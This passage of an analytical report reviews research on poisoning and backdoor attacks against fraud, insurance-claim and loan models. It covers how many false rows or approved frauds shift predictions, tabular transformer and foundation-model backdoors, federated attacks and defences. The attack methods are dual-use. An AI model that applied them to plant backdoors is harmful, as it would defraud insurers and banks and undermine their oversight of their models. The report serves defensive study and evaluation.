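| Effect on the target | One row halved the prediction for the same case; predictions for variants also fell after a few rows | Most attacks needed at least 200 identical rows to clear the copied case; varied rows mostly failed |
| Effect on overall performance | No visible rise in error | Recall and precision stayed the same |

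The attack worked on the health data with all three patterns and both kinds of model. A single row, less than 0.01% of the training data, was enough to halve one prediction. An insurer that set premiums from these predictions would undercharge customers with the pattern. This is an integrity failure, although no fraud is approved.

On the motor data, the most effective pattern needed 40 identical rows before the neural network cleared the copied claim. The median score of the 20 variants fell below the threshold only after more than 200 rows, and the trees needed still more. A median below the threshold means only that about half of the variants passed, compared with the 94% success rate in the earlier example. When the added rows varied, they had little effect on the trees, and only one of the three patterns worked at all against the neural network. Kühlem and colleagues also wrote a program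 to search for more effective rows, but it found none that were much better.

Overall performance stayed level in both cases, including on the motor data after 1,000 rows were added. Recall and precision were stable whether attacks succeeded or failed, so they can't be used to tell whether a backdoor is present.

### Why the motor models were harder to alter

Kühlem and colleagues suggest that the data were the main cause. The health data have fewer fields, and some influential fields contain rare values. When a value is rare, few genuine cases offset the added ones, as in the neighbourhood example. The best motor pattern fits this explanation. It included a make of car that occurred only three times in the training data, and it lost much of its effect when the team changed the make.

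They also point to the motor models' emphasis on recall. These models caught 88 of the 92 frauds in the test set, but the tree model flagged 639 of the 1,450 honest claims, or 44%. In training, one fraud counted as much as about 60 honest claims in the tree model and 16 in the neural network, and both models trained on additional artificial frauds. An added row labeled "legitimate" therefore had little weight against any real fraud that resembled it. A bank that can't accept stopping 44% of its honest customers would probably give frauds less weight, and might lose some of this accidental protection.

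The difference between the tasks probably mattered too. The health models were trained to reduce squared error, so a training row's influence grew with the size of its error. A row that was off by 12,000 had twelve times the influence of one that was off by 1,000, which was roughly the tree model's average test error. Fraud models are usually trained with a loss function that limits each row's influence. Success was also defined differently, because any large fall in a predicted amount counted, while a fraud score had to cross a threshold.

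Changing a model's complexity had mixed effects on how easily it could be altered. Cutting the health network from 52,291 parameters to 2,641 made no clear difference, and enlarging the motor network from 701 to 43,001 made it only slightly easier to alter. Smaller tree models were somewhat harder to alter on the health data. On the motor data, two moderately larger tree models were about as easy to alter as the original, but a "highly complex" one was far easier.

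The minimum leaf size may explain much of that last result. In the original motor model, each leaf (an end point of a tree) had to contain at least 170 training rows. The highly complex version lowered this minimum to 20. With a minimum of 170, a small group of added rows cannot have a leaf to itself, so the model averages it with genuine claims. The two moderately larger models kept the old minimum and did not react, which fits this explanation. But the team changed several settings at once in the highly complex model, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of this one. *CatBack* (2025) reports success rates above 98% against XGBoost on census data, so boosted trees are not resistant in general.

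Removing duplicate rows during data preparation can also stop an attack. Kühlem and colleagues note that an insurer that does this would reduce hundreds of identical additions to one. On the motor data, this would defeat the only version of the attack that worked at all well. The copies would stand out there anyway, because the original motor data contain no duplicates. Removing duplicates would achieve much less on the health data, where one added row was enough to halve a prediction.

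Data preparation can also remove part of a pattern by accident. For the neural networks, the team dropped columns that had little correlation with the outcome, so a pattern that relied on one of those columns would have lost that part. An outsider who does not know how the insurer prepares its data cannot predict this loss, but an insider may be able to.

### What small public datasets can show about a bank

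Nobody appears to have repeated the Debeka experiment on the same motor claims. Kure and colleagues came closest with their insurance data, but they tested flipped labels, not a backdoor. The contrast between the two Debeka datasets therefore rests on one study that used three patterns for each.

Even if the experiment were repeated, it would still be unclear how the numbers scale to larger datasets. On the motor data, 200 added rows equal 1.6% of the original training set. For a bank with 10 million training rows, 1.6% would be about 160,000 rows, far too many for most attackers to add, but 200 rows would not be. If the outcome depends mainly on how many genuine cases resemble the added ones, neither the percentage nor the row count would carry over. A bank can find out how many rows an attack would need only by testing on its own data.

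Small test sets also contain few frauds. The motor test set has 92, so each missed fraud lowers recall by 1.1 percentage points, and a rare pattern may not occur among them. Researchers therefore have to create the cases on which they measure an attack, and a real customer might not be able to submit such cases. Kühlem and colleagues kept their values plausible, but point out that a claimant can't freely choose details such as age or place of residence.

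The public card data pose a greater problem of this kind. The publishers converted most fields into anonymous numerical components and left out the card numbers. A researcher can change a component but cannot tell which real payment, if any, would produce the new value. Without card numbers, nobody can rebuild a customer's history, which provides many of the features a bank's model uses.

Public datasets also come already labelled, so a researcher can simply add a row labelled "legitimate". A bank would first approve the payment and wait to see whether anyone complained before assigning that label. Kühlem and colleagues consider access to the training data a bigger obstacle than designing the attack, and rate the risk from outsiders as relatively low in their scenarios. They see insiders as a more serious threat and also mention brokers and local branches, which supply data to the insurer.

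The quality of a public dataset can be uncertain. Kühlem and colleagues could not establish where the motor data came from. Two earlier studies of these data reported both precision and recall of around 90% or more, while the Debeka models reached a precision of 12%, and the team could not retrace how the earlier results were obtained. According to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers in 17 fields in which information from test data or from the future had leaked into training.

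Small datasets are better for comparing models under identical conditions. The Debeka team could retrain a model after each addition of false rows and track the target separately from the overall metrics, which a bank cannot do with a suspected attack in its own past data. A bank could run the same kind of test on an isolated copy of its model, using its own data preparation steps and class weights, to learn how many false rows the model can withstand.

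## Loan records and other tables: altering a few fields

Most research on backdoors uses images, so the teams that first tested backdoors on loans and similar records had to adapt methods made for images. Every pixel in an image has the same scale, and neighbouring pixels form shapes. In a loan table, one column holds an amount in euros, another a number of years, and a third a category such as the purpose of the loan. A change of one unit is trivial in the amount but serious in the number of past bankruptcies. The columns could also be in any order, so neighbouring columns don't form patterns as neighbouring pixels do.

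Some combinations of values are also impossible. A 19-year-old borrower cannot have 25 years of employment. Software often stores a category as a series of yes-or-no columns, one for each option, and a row with "yes" in both the "tenant" and "owner" columns is an error. Simple validation rules catch such rows.

Those rules do not catch ordinary values in a rare combination. Suppose a table holds 100,000 loans, of which 40,000 went to tenants and 30,000 paid for home renovation. Tenants seldom renovate, so only 150 loans combine the two. If someone adds 300 false rows with this combination, the share of tenants rises from 40.0% to 40.2% and the share of renovation loans from 30.0% to 30.2%. Checking each column separately would reveal nothing odd, even though two-thirds of the 450 rows with this combination are now false.

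### Loans and five kinds of model

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023, revised 2025), Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues systematically tested these attacks on a loan dataset of 589,000 records with 68 fields and two classes. They also used public data on forests, particle collisions and astronomical objects, and a synthetic table.

Three of the five models (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) were transformers, neural networks that learn which fields to use together. The other two were DeepFM, another neural network, and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. The attacker in these tests could alter training rows but did not know which model would be trained on them. An insider or a data supplier might be in that position.

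| Marker in the altered rows | Labels | Share of rows altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values outside the normal range, in one to three fields | Changed | 0.5% was enough in most cases | Close to 100% |
| Ordinary values in three fields, in a combination that no clean row contained | Changed | Up to 3% | Close to 100% in most cases |
| A value outside the normal range, in one field | Unchanged | On the loan data, about twice the rate needed with changed labels | Above 90% in most cases |

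Clean accuracy stayed very close to the baseline in most experiments. A bank that checked its columns for values outside their normal range would catch the first and third attacks in the table. The second is harder to notice, but it needed more false rows. For the loan data, 3% is up to 17,700 rows. A supplier could slip that many into a delivery, but a single borrower could not.

The attack's success rate also varied between training runs. When DeepFM was trained on loan data with 3% of the rows altered to carry ordinary values, the rates in five runs were 81%, 92%, 95%, 98% and 99%. An attacker who gets only one chance, at the bank's next retraining, could not count on the highest rate.

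### Altered rows with correct labels

In the variant with unchanged labels, Pleiter and colleagues put the marker only in rows that already had the attacker's chosen label. In fraud data, these would be genuine payments, correctly labelled as legitimate, with one field altered. An investigator who rechecked the labels would find them all correct. But because the marker appears only in rows labelled "legitimate", the model can learn to treat it as a sign of legitimacy.

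Poisoning the model without changing labels usually takes more altered rows, probably because the other fields already explain the label and the marker adds little. On the forest data, the attack on TabNet needed 37 altered rows when it changed the labels and about 121 when it did not. Without label changes, the attack failed to reach satisfactory success rates in some tests with more than two classes, especially on SAINT.

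Paladini and colleagues treat a bank's control of its labels as a firm limit on outside attackers. That limit is weaker if an attacker can plant a backdoor with correctly labeled records. But Pleiter and colleagues edited the table directly and used a value outside the normal range, which might not be possible in a real payment or application. They did not test unchanged labels together with ordinary values, so their experiment doesn't show how well the least conspicuous version of the attack would work.

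### A model that misjudges one loan in three

All five models classified only 66% or 67% of the loans correctly before any attack. Accuracy this low would make a backdoor harder for a bank to notice.

Suppose a clean model catches 67% of bad loans and a test set contains 10,000 of them, 50 with the attacker's pattern. If an altered model approves all 50, recall falls from 67% to about 66.7%. This drop is half the standard error of the difference between two test periods, compared with 0.7 standard errors in the earlier payment example, where the clean model caught 80%. The drop is smaller because the weaker model already missed more of the loans with the pattern, and its measured recall also varies more by chance. An auditor reading its errors would have to find the 50 loans among about 3,330 missed ones, compared with 2,040 in the payment example.

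A single wrong approval is weak evidence of poisoning, because the clean model makes many too. The correct label for a loan may also arrive long after the approval, since a borrower may default only after years of regular payments.

The weak baseline also affects how to read the attack success rate. If the clean model already approves a third of bad loans, a success rate near 100% means the poisoning accounts for about two-thirds of the approvals. In a more extreme case from the particle data, the clean model already gave the attacker's label to most rows once the team had inserted the ordinary-value marker. A high success rate on those rows is therefore weak evidence of the poisoning's effect.

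### CatBack: numbers and categories together

Earlier attacks on tables mostly altered numerical fields. *CatBack*, published in November 2025 by three members of the same team, converts each category into a number so that one procedure can alter both numerical and categorical fields. The altered rows can have different values because each also depends on the original row. The team tested four models (XGBoost, TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) on five datasets, and altered between 1% and 10% of the training rows.

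The table shows the results for XGBoost with 1% of rows altered. XGBoost is the model closest to those that most banks at the ECB's workshops described. The ranges cover the different labels that the team chose as the target.

| Data | Rows altered (approx.) | Accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 260 | 85.2% | 85.1–85.4% | 98.5–99.1% |
| Bank marketing | 89 | 85.3% | 84.7–84.9% | 93.6–95.2% |
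| Forest cover | 4,650 | 96.5% | 96.5–98.7% | Above 99.9% |
| Card payments, target "legitimate" | 2,280 | 99.95% | 99.96% | 99.87% |
| Card payments, target "fraud" | 2,280 | 99.95% | 99.96% | 99.93% |

The neural networks also exceeded 90% in most cases at this rate, though TabNet reached only 83% for one label on the census data and 85% for one on the marketing data. Clean accuracy mostly stayed near the baseline, but on the particle data, the altered FT-Transformer scored about 84% and the clean one 79.4%. False rows should not improve a model by more than four points, so the team probably trained the two differently, which could have hidden a small loss of accuracy.

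When *CatBack* repeated the earlier study's ordinary-value attack on the census data with 2% of the rows altered, it succeeded on only 2% to 19% of rows, depending on the model. About 24% of the census records carry the target label even without the attack. On the bank-marketing data, the same attack reached 99% with XGBoost and 24% with TabNet. Success near 100% therefore depends on the table and the model, which limits what the earlier study can show. All three *CatBack* authors had worked on that study, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the lower rates.

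### Why 99.87% on card payments may mean nothing

The card data are the same 284,807 payments from 2013 that Fashoto and colleagues used. The figure of 99.87% is probably very weak evidence about fraud, even though the row with target "legitimate" appears to show just what a bank fears.

If the test set is a fifth of the data, it has about 57,000 payments, including 98 frauds. A single run could not have produced a success rate of 99.87% on the frauds alone, because one miss would have lowered the rate to 99.0%. The team therefore seems to have also put the marker into legitimate payments and counted those.

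Legitimate payments make up 99.83% of the data, so a model that approved everything would be right nearly every time. A success rate of 99.87% means that the model flagged about 74 of the 57,000 payments. A clean model that caught 74 of the 98 frauds and raised no false alarms would get the same rate. The result is therefore consistent with a backdoor that works perfectly on some frauds or with no backdoor at all. A separate success rate for frauds would distinguish between the two.

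The row with target "fraud" is better evidence that the model learned the marker, because a clean model flags only about 0.2% of payments. But this backdoor blocks honest customers and lets no fraud through. It would also be easy to notice in the training data, because it would add 2,280 false fraud cases to about 394 real ones.

*CatBack* also tested the attack on Vertex AI, a Google service that cleans data and trains models automatically. With 2% of rows altered, success rates on the five datasets ranged from 97% to 100%, and the service gave no warning. The test shows that a commercial training service can carry a backdoor from a customer's data into the model. It does not show fraud getting approved, because the target label on the card data was again "fraud".

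Two further experiments tested the attack under conditions closer to a bank's. In the first, the attacker could see only a tenth of the data when designing the marker. The attack's success rate stayed above 99% on the three largest datasets but fell to between 52% and 83% on the bank-marketing data. In the second, the team shifted the values in a quarter of the columns to mimic a change in customers' habits, then retrained the models on partly shifted data. The success rate against TabNet fell to 19% on the census data and 24% on the forest data, while the rate against SAINT stayed above 91% on both. Ordinary retraining may therefore weaken a backdoor, but a bank cannot rely on it to do so.

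### Rows that a model reads at decision time

All the attacks so far act through training. A newer kind of model, the tabular foundation model, is trained to make predictions across many tables before a firm uses it. The firm then gives it the new case along with a set of labelled rows, called the context. The model uses these rows to predict the new case's label, without changing its parameters.

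Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether false rows in the context work like false rows in a training set. They gave two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, 2,000 labelled records of network traffic and used them to separate attacks from harmless connections. When ten of the 2,000 rows carried a marker and the label "harmless", TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of the attacks with that marker as harmless and TabICL 99.7%, averaged over five trials. With 40 or more altered rows, both models classified all the marked attacks as harmless. Even with 400 altered rows, clean accuracy was above 99.8%.

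The marker deliberately set the chosen fields to an extreme value, ten standard deviations above their average, where a bank might expect few or no genuine payments. The ten false rows would then be the only ones among the 2,000 examples that resembled a marked attack, with no genuine rows to counter their effect. Nassiri and colleagues also tried weaker markers but do not give separate results for them, so the experiment cannot show how many rows an attacker would need with values that pass a range check.

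Network intrusions also differ from fraud. The models classified more than 99% of ordinary test rows correctly, and the 2,000 examples contained equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections. A random sample of 2,000 card payments would contain perhaps three or four frauds, so a bank would have to select its examples, and that selection would affect how much influence ten false rows could have. XGBoost was also included, with a success rate of zero, but it was trained on clean rows, so this result doesn't measure how well boosted trees resist poisoning.

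In another test, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context. Filling up to 20% of the context with rows close to the opposite class made no clear difference to accuracy, which is reassuring about availability. The team did not measure whether a careful selection could make the model accept one chosen pattern, so the test does not show whether this kind of integrity attack would work.

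Only banks that adopt the newer tabular foundation models face this risk. Retraining a model produces a new version, which staff can test, but a tabular foundation model's decisions can change as soon as someone updates its file of examples, while its version number stays the same. A bank would need to protect that file as it protects training data and treat each update as a new model version. The repair would at least be quick, since replacing the false rows removes the backdoor without retraining.

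### Training by several institutions together

Banks that want to learn from one another's frauds without sharing customer records can use federated learning. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a coordinator, which averages them into a joint model. The cycle then repeats. No bank can inspect the rows another bank trained on. Many systems also use secure aggregation, which masks each bank's update so that the coordinator sees only the total. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025) points out that this protects privacy but can hide a harmful update.

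In an early experiment on backdoors in joint models, Xie, Huang and colleagues (*DBA*, 2020) divided about 1.8 million US loans by state to simulate 51 participants. Three hostile participants each trained on a different part of a marker that covered six fields. The joint model learned to respond to the whole marker, although no participant had used all of it. Accuracy on other loans did not fall, even when the hostile participants enlarged their updates to outweigh the rest. In one setting the marker still worked on 86% of loans 20 rounds after the last harmful update, while in another its success rate had dropped to zero. Both attacks the team compared did poorly or failed on the loan data under two stricter rules for combining updates.

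The model predicted the current status of existing loans, partly from their latest payments, which is quite different from deciding whether to lend. The attacker's label was a status that fewer than one loan in 1,000 had. The altered fields included entries from the borrower's credit history, which an applicant cannot set, and their new values were higher than any in the original data.

The hostile participants also had unusual influence. In the tests with repeated poisoning, the team included all three of them in every round of ten, so three of the ten updates were harmful. Random selection from the 51 participants would have included an average of 0.6 hostile participants per round.

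Xie and colleagues concluded that the attack was stronger when several participants each used part of the marker than when one participant used all of it. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, object that the split attack also had more attackers. In 875 training runs on images, they compared one attacker with several who each used the full marker, and compared that group with an equal number of attackers who each used only part of it. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the marker among equally well-tuned attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

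It is uncertain whether this also holds for loans. In another test, Xie and colleagues let the single attacker act as many times as the split attackers did together and add the same total number of false rows. The split attack still did better on loans, but it did worse on two of the three image datasets. Lian and colleagues did not test tables.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* describes a fraud-detection scenario in which one member of an interbank network lowers the joint model's recall for certain types of transaction, to create a safe route for money laundering. The survey does not report a test of this attack. The loan experiment makes the attack plausible, but data from real banks differ in ways that loans from different US states do not, and a consortium may know its members well enough to deter an attack.

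### Does the number of altered rows matter, or their share?

As with the motor-claims experiment, it is unclear how this result would scale to a bank with ten million training rows. On the forest data, the 37 altered rows were 0.01% of the training set. At the bank, 37 rows might also be enough if the attack depends on the number of altered rows, but an attacker would need 1,000 if it depends on their share of the training set.

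The experiments on tables cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned records from the effect of their share of the data. Each team varied the poisoning rate on a table of fixed size, so the number and the share rose together. To tell the effects apart, researchers would have to repeat one attack on samples of different sizes from the same data.

Comparing studies does not help much either. About 89 altered rows, or 1%, gave *CatBack* a success rate of roughly 94% against XGBoost on bank-marketing data. In the Debeka experiment on motor claims, 1,000 varied rows, or 8%, had little effect on boosted trees. The weaker attack used more rows, by both number and share. The Debeka model's heavy weighting of fraud and its large minimum leaf size may help explain this, and the two teams also built their false rows differently.

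The example of the renovating tenants suggests when the share of false rows matters and when their number matters. Suppose again that a model follows the majority of similar training rows. In the table of 100,000 loans, 150 genuine rows have the combination, so an attacker needs 151 false ones. In a table of ten million loans with the same mix of borrowers, 15,000 genuine rows have it, so the attacker needs 15,001. The share matters here because it stays at about 0.15% as the table grows. If no genuine row has the combination, only the number of false rows matters, because a larger table adds no genuine rows to outweigh them.

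The settings of a real model can affect whether the attacker needs a fixed number of rows or a share of the table. With a minimum leaf size of 170 rows, as in the Debeka model, the attacker must reach the same number whether the table is small or large. If the bank raises the minimum as its data grow, the requirement becomes closer to a share of the table.

In joint training, an attack's success without defences depends largely on the share of hostile participants, as *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found in a study of handwriting recognition. But that share can be tiny if they manipulate their updates directly. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that eight hostile ones (0.01%) were enough for a 50% success rate, while an attack through false training data alone needed 400. One hostile bank in a consortium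 of ten would be 10% of the participants.

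## Bank transfers: frauds that enter the training data as approved payments

The teams that poisoned loan and claims data could edit the tables, but a thief who steals from bank accounts cannot. In 2023, Paladini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano simulated a thief who can only send transfers from his victims' accounts, while the bank labels each transfer as fraudulent or legitimate.

### How an approved fraud changes the next model

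Suppose a thief uses malware or a fake login page to take control of a customer's online banking, then transfers money to his own account. If the model flags the transfer, the bank blocks the customer's account and investigates. If the model approves it and nobody complains, the bank stores it as legitimate.

That record can affect later scores in two ways. First, it joins the customer's history. If ten earlier transfers averaged €300, one approved fraud of €900 raises the average to about €355, so the next large transfer looks slightly less unusual even without retraining. Second, it enters the next training run with a false label. Only the second effect is poisoning, because the first does not change the model.

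These frauds carry no marker, unlike the altered training rows in a backdoor attack. They imitate the victim's normal transfers, so the chosen pattern is the behaviour of certain customers' accounts. The first fraud also has to get past a clean model, whereas a model with a backdoor is already altered when the first marked fraud arrives. That first success is therefore evasion, and poisoning can explain only the approval of later frauds that the clean model would have flagged.

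The damage might also spread beyond the victims. Each detector in the simulation is a single model for all customers, so what it learns from one account could affect how it classifies payments by customers with similar habits. Paladini and colleagues do not report how the altered models handled frauds on other customers' accounts.

### Thirty victims, eight weeks, six detectors

The simulation used real transfers from an Italian bank. The main dataset covers October 2014 to February 2015 and has 470,950 legitimate transfers, which experts had checked by hand. Real frauds were scarce (627 at most), so the team added artificial ones until about 1% of the transfers were fraudulent.

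The team tested six detectors: a logistic regression, an SVM, a neural network, a random forest, XGBoost and an "active learning" system. The last combined the random forest with a second network to detect unusual transfers.

Each attack lasted eight weeks and had 30 randomly chosen victims. The bank retrained its model every one or two weeks on the new transfers, including the approved frauds, and gave recent transfers more weight. An account became safe only when the model flagged a fraud on it.

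Before sending a fraud, the attacker tested it on his own model. An attacker with full knowledge had an exact copy of the bank's model. One with partial knowledge knew which features the bank computed and how often it retrained its model, but not which algorithm it used. One with no knowledge of the system had only some of the victims' past transfers. The last two attackers trained substitute models on older data from the same bank, and these models rejected roughly nine in ten of the frauds the attackers considered.

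The team also varied how fast the attacker increased the sums, and ran each combination three times. The table shows average results with fortnightly retraining. "Limited knowledge" covers both partial knowledge and none.

| Detector | False positive rate before the attack | Victims protected, limited knowledge | Loss, limited knowledge | Loss, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | 83–90% | €47,000–63,000 | €213,000–328,000 |
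| Random forest | 7.3% | 84–91% | €42,000–105,000 | €265,000–347,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 62–77% | €117,000–265,000 | €363,000–468,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 53–70% | €188,000–388,000 | €362,000–871,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 54–80% | €218,000–310,000 | €461,000–555,000 |
| SVM | 4.4% | 57–67% | €187,000–350,000 | €836,000–1,029,000 |

When the attacker had limited knowledge, the detectors eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims, but often after he had already taken money. When he had full knowledge, he sent only frauds that his copy of the bank's model had approved, so the bank's model approved them all and protected nobody. This result follows from the design of the test and is not evidence of poisoning.

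The random forest and the active learning system had the lowest losses but also raised the most false alarms. All six detectors caught between 90% and 94% of ordinary frauds before the attack, but the active learning system wrongly flagged more than twice as many legitimate transfers as the SVM. Some of the two detectors' resistance may therefore come from stricter thresholds and not from their algorithms. A fairer comparison would set all six detectors to the same false positive rate.

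Knowing the bank's features and retraining schedule gave the attacker no consistent advantage. Losses rose against the random forest, but against XGBoost they were mostly no higher than with no knowledge. Having the whole model made far more difference, raising losses against the random forest to between 4.7 and 6.3 times those caused by an attacker with no knowledge. These results suggest that a bank gains more from guarding copies of the model and its training data than from keeping its list of features secret.

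### Overall performance during the attack

Paladini and colleagues report recall, precision and AUC before the attack but not during it, so their experiment does not directly show that the detectors' overall performance held up. That performance can still be estimated from the number of frauds involved.

The reported poisoning rates imply that the detectors approved 55 to 114 frauds per attack when the attacker had limited knowledge, or 0.01% to 0.02% of about 476,000 transfers. With full knowledge, the attacker got roughly 100 to 200 frauds approved.

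In one of the attacks on XGBoost, the model approved about 96 of 136 frauds. Suppose that the same two months contained 1,700 other frauds, in line with the 1% average, and that the model still caught 93.6% of them. True recall across all the frauds would then be 88.8%, and a bank would almost certainly notice a drop of nearly five points. But the bank has stored the 96 approved frauds as legitimate, so of the 136 it counts only the 40 flagged ones as frauds. Measured recall therefore rises slightly, to 93.7%.

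In this example, the attack does not show up in overall metrics because its frauds are not labeled as fraud. These frauds make up more than 7% of all frauds in the period, enough to lower recall noticeably if the bank knew about them.

### How much of the loss came from retraining

To measure the effect of poisoning, a researcher could run the same attack twice. In one run the bank would retrain on everything it had approved, and in the other it would first remove the attacker's frauds from the training data. The difference in losses would be due to poisoning. Paladini and colleagues compared only weekly and fortnightly retraining, so the losses they measured combine the effects of evasion, changes in customers' histories and poisoning.

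An earlier Politecnico study, *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), provides a rough baseline. It tested similar frauds on transfers from a single bank over almost the same months, but without retraining the detectors during the attack. The next table compares how many of the submitted frauds the detectors approved in each study when the attacker knew nothing about the system.

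| Detector | Approved without retraining (2020) | Approved with fortnightly retraining (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 60–63% | 49–62% |
| Active learning | 54–84% | 53–64% |
| XGBoost | 80–87% | 69–70% |
| Neural network | 85–89% | 75–83% |
| Logistic regression | 98–100% | 73–79% |

High approval rates do not require poisoning. But the table cannot show that retraining had no effect, because the two studies differ in other ways. The 2020 detectors flagged only the most suspicious 1% of transfers, while the 2023 detectors flagged about 5% to 10%. Even among ordinary frauds, the 2020 logistic regression caught only 46%. The studies also differed in the amounts stolen per transfer and the number of victims, so their losses are not comparable.

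The timing of detection also points to evasion. With limited knowledge and fortnightly retraining, the median flagged fraud came less than 14 days into the attack in 34 of 36 combinations of detector, knowledge and pace. If the model was first retrained after two weeks, a version not yet trained on any approved fraud made at least half of the detections in nearly every case. Whether a victim was protected therefore depended heavily on the first attempts.

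The total stolen from accounts that the clean model failed to protect grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week. This growth is less clear evidence that retraining made the model worse, because the amounts could have grown in this way even if the bank had never retrained. The attacker planned to take more each time, and each approved fraud made the next one look more normal in the customer's history.

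Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall between weekly and fortnightly retraining. If poisoning caused most of the loss, weekly retraining should have helped the attacker, because his approved frauds would have reached the model sooner. The one clear exception was the neural network, against which an attacker with full knowledge stole €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly retraining and €461,000 to €555,000 with fortnightly retraining. This is the best sign in the study that retraining itself can do harm, but it comes from one detector and an attacker with an exact copy of it.

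Lunghi and colleagues doubt that fraudsters can add enough transactions to matter, and these results do not settle the question. The Milan attackers got dozens of frauds into the training data, but nobody has shown how much those rows changed the model. Even so, *When AI Meets Wall Street* lists benign-looking frauds in the training data as a way to shift a fraud model's decisions.

### Training on artificial frauds with correct labels

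Paladini and colleagues also tested a countermeasure in which the bank trains its model on artificial examples of well-disguised fraud before a thief attempts the real thing. To create them, the bank takes genuine transfers at random and keeps the amount and time, which a thief can imitate, but replaces details that are harder to copy, such as the usual recipient and connection. The altered transfers still resemble normal customer behaviour in most respects.

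The bank runs these artificial frauds through a preliminary model and keeps only those that the model approves. It labels them "fraud", replaces the original transfers in the training data with them, and trains the final model. It repeats the whole procedure at each retraining.

The countermeasure worked best with XGBoost. When the attacker had limited knowledge, it cut losses from a range of €117,000 to €265,000 to at most €3,270, and the attacker stole nothing in four of the six cases. Losses against the random forest fell to between zero and €30,000. The neural network remained much weaker, with losses of up to €164,000. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the countermeasure reduced losses by 18% to 84%, depending on the detector and the attacker's pace.

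The paper contradicts itself about the worst result. According to its introduction, the countermeasure lowered average losses by 31.89% to 95.55% in the less successful cases with limited attacker knowledge. But the results section describes 31.89% as an increase, and the detailed figures confirm this. When an attacker with no knowledge moved cautiously against the active learning system, losses were €46,622 without the countermeasure and €61,491 with it. With weekly retraining, the largest increase was 38.70%.

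These increases may be due to chance, because each figure is an average of only three runs and can change considerably with the choice of victims. When Paladini and colleagues tried a rival defence on the random forest, losses rose by 46% in one scenario and fell by 32% in another, and they attribute such swings to the choice of victims. An increase of 32% is within that range, as are some of the smaller reductions they credit to the countermeasure. The near-total reductions for XGBoost are far outside it.

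The countermeasure works mainly against the first attempts. The median time to detection fell to between two and five days, so fewer approved frauds reached the training data. Once a fraud got through, the detectors were less effective at stopping later ones, and in some cases the total stolen grew faster from week to week than without the countermeasure. In effect, the method prevents poisoning by making evasion harder, but does little to repair a model that has already learned from approved frauds.

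The favourable results also depend on how the team tuned the method. The best share of artificial frauds varied from 10% for XGBoost to 50% for the SVM. The team chose these shares using frauds from its own earlier full-knowledge attacks, then tested the tuned method against the same kind of attack. A real bank would not have examples of its next attacker's frauds. The team did not test attackers who adapt to the countermeasure and left that to future research.

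Two existing defences did not help consistently. One looks for anomalies by comparing new data with a trusted set, but these frauds resemble the customer's normal transfers. The other, tested only on the neural network, trains the model on examples altered by a method from image recognition. Against an attacker with no knowledge, average losses were 13% higher with this defence than with none. Both failures suggest that artificial frauds are useful only if they look like frauds a thief could commit.

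### What the extra false alarms would cost

The countermeasure increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. It had little effect on ordinary fraud detection for most models, but the SVM and the active learning system lost some recall when the share of artificial frauds was high.

These percentages are relative to the existing number of false alarms, in each of which the bank delays or refuses a customer's legitimate transfer. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of legitimate transfers would raise about 8,400 false alarms in two months of the Milan data. An increase of 13% would add about 1,100, and an increase of 83% about 7,000.

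Whether the countermeasure is worthwhile depends on how often such attacks occur. Against an attacker with no knowledge, it saved an average of €185,000 per attack with XGBoost. With one attack every two months, that saving would cover 7,000 extra false alarms if each cost less than €27, or 1,100 if each cost less than €165. With one attack a year, the limits fall to about €4 and €27. A phone call from an investigator could easily cost more than €4, so a bank that rarely faces such attacks might lose money on the countermeasure.

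The calculation leaves out any ordinary frauds that the altered model catches or misses, and it uses the range of false positives across all six detectors because the summary does not give separate figures for each. A bank could get its own figures for ordinary frauds and false positives by training a second model with artificial frauds and running it alongside the live one for a few weeks.

### Other attacks and defences from Milan

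Later work at the Politecnico shows how much the results depend on the attack. In *AdvBench*, a 2024 master's thesis, Biarese adapted five more methods of generating frauds and tested them against five types of detector, again with retraining every two weeks. Several of these methods came from image recognition and use the gradient to calculate which small changes would lower a model's fraud score fastest. Their frauds were more likely to be approved once submitted, but stole far less money unless the attacker knew everything about the detector.

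A bank that judged these attacks only by the share of frauds approved would rank them wrongly, because an attacker who sends a few tiny transfers can have a success rate near 100% and steal little. Biarese suggests that the gradient methods did worse because the attacker's substitute model was less accurate. The best defence may also depend on the attack.

In 2025, the Politecnico group compared six defences against two kinds of poisoning attack, again using transfers from an Italian bank. The first attack works through the features of a transfer. The most effective defence against it used a neural network that the bank had hardened in advance. This defence reduced losses by 28% on average, and by up to 47% when the attacker had no knowledge. When the attacker had full knowledge, a different defence did best, cutting losses by 23%.

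In the second attack, the attacker chooses frauds by solving an optimisation problem. A defence called Rad-X performed best against this attack in every scenario, reducing losses by 56% on average. It stopped almost all theft by attackers with limited knowledge, but only 13% when the attacker knew the whole system. No single defence was best against both attacks, so a bank that chose a defence by simulating only one of them could be poorly protected against the other.

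The comparison is also a reason for caution about the near-perfect results for XGBoost. The best of six defences achieved an average reduction of only 28%, although the figures come from different attacks and detectors and do not measure the artificial-fraud method alone. All these experiments come from one university and mostly rely on artificial frauds. An independent test on another bank's data would be more informative than attacking the same transfers again.

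### Would the victims stay silent?

In the 2023 simulation, account holders never report a theft, which is hard to believe given the losses. An attacker with limited knowledge took an average of €1,400 to €12,900 from each victim in eight weeks, depending on the scenario, and one with full knowledge took an average of €34,000. Few customers would overlook a loss of €34,000, though some might overlook €1,400 for a while.

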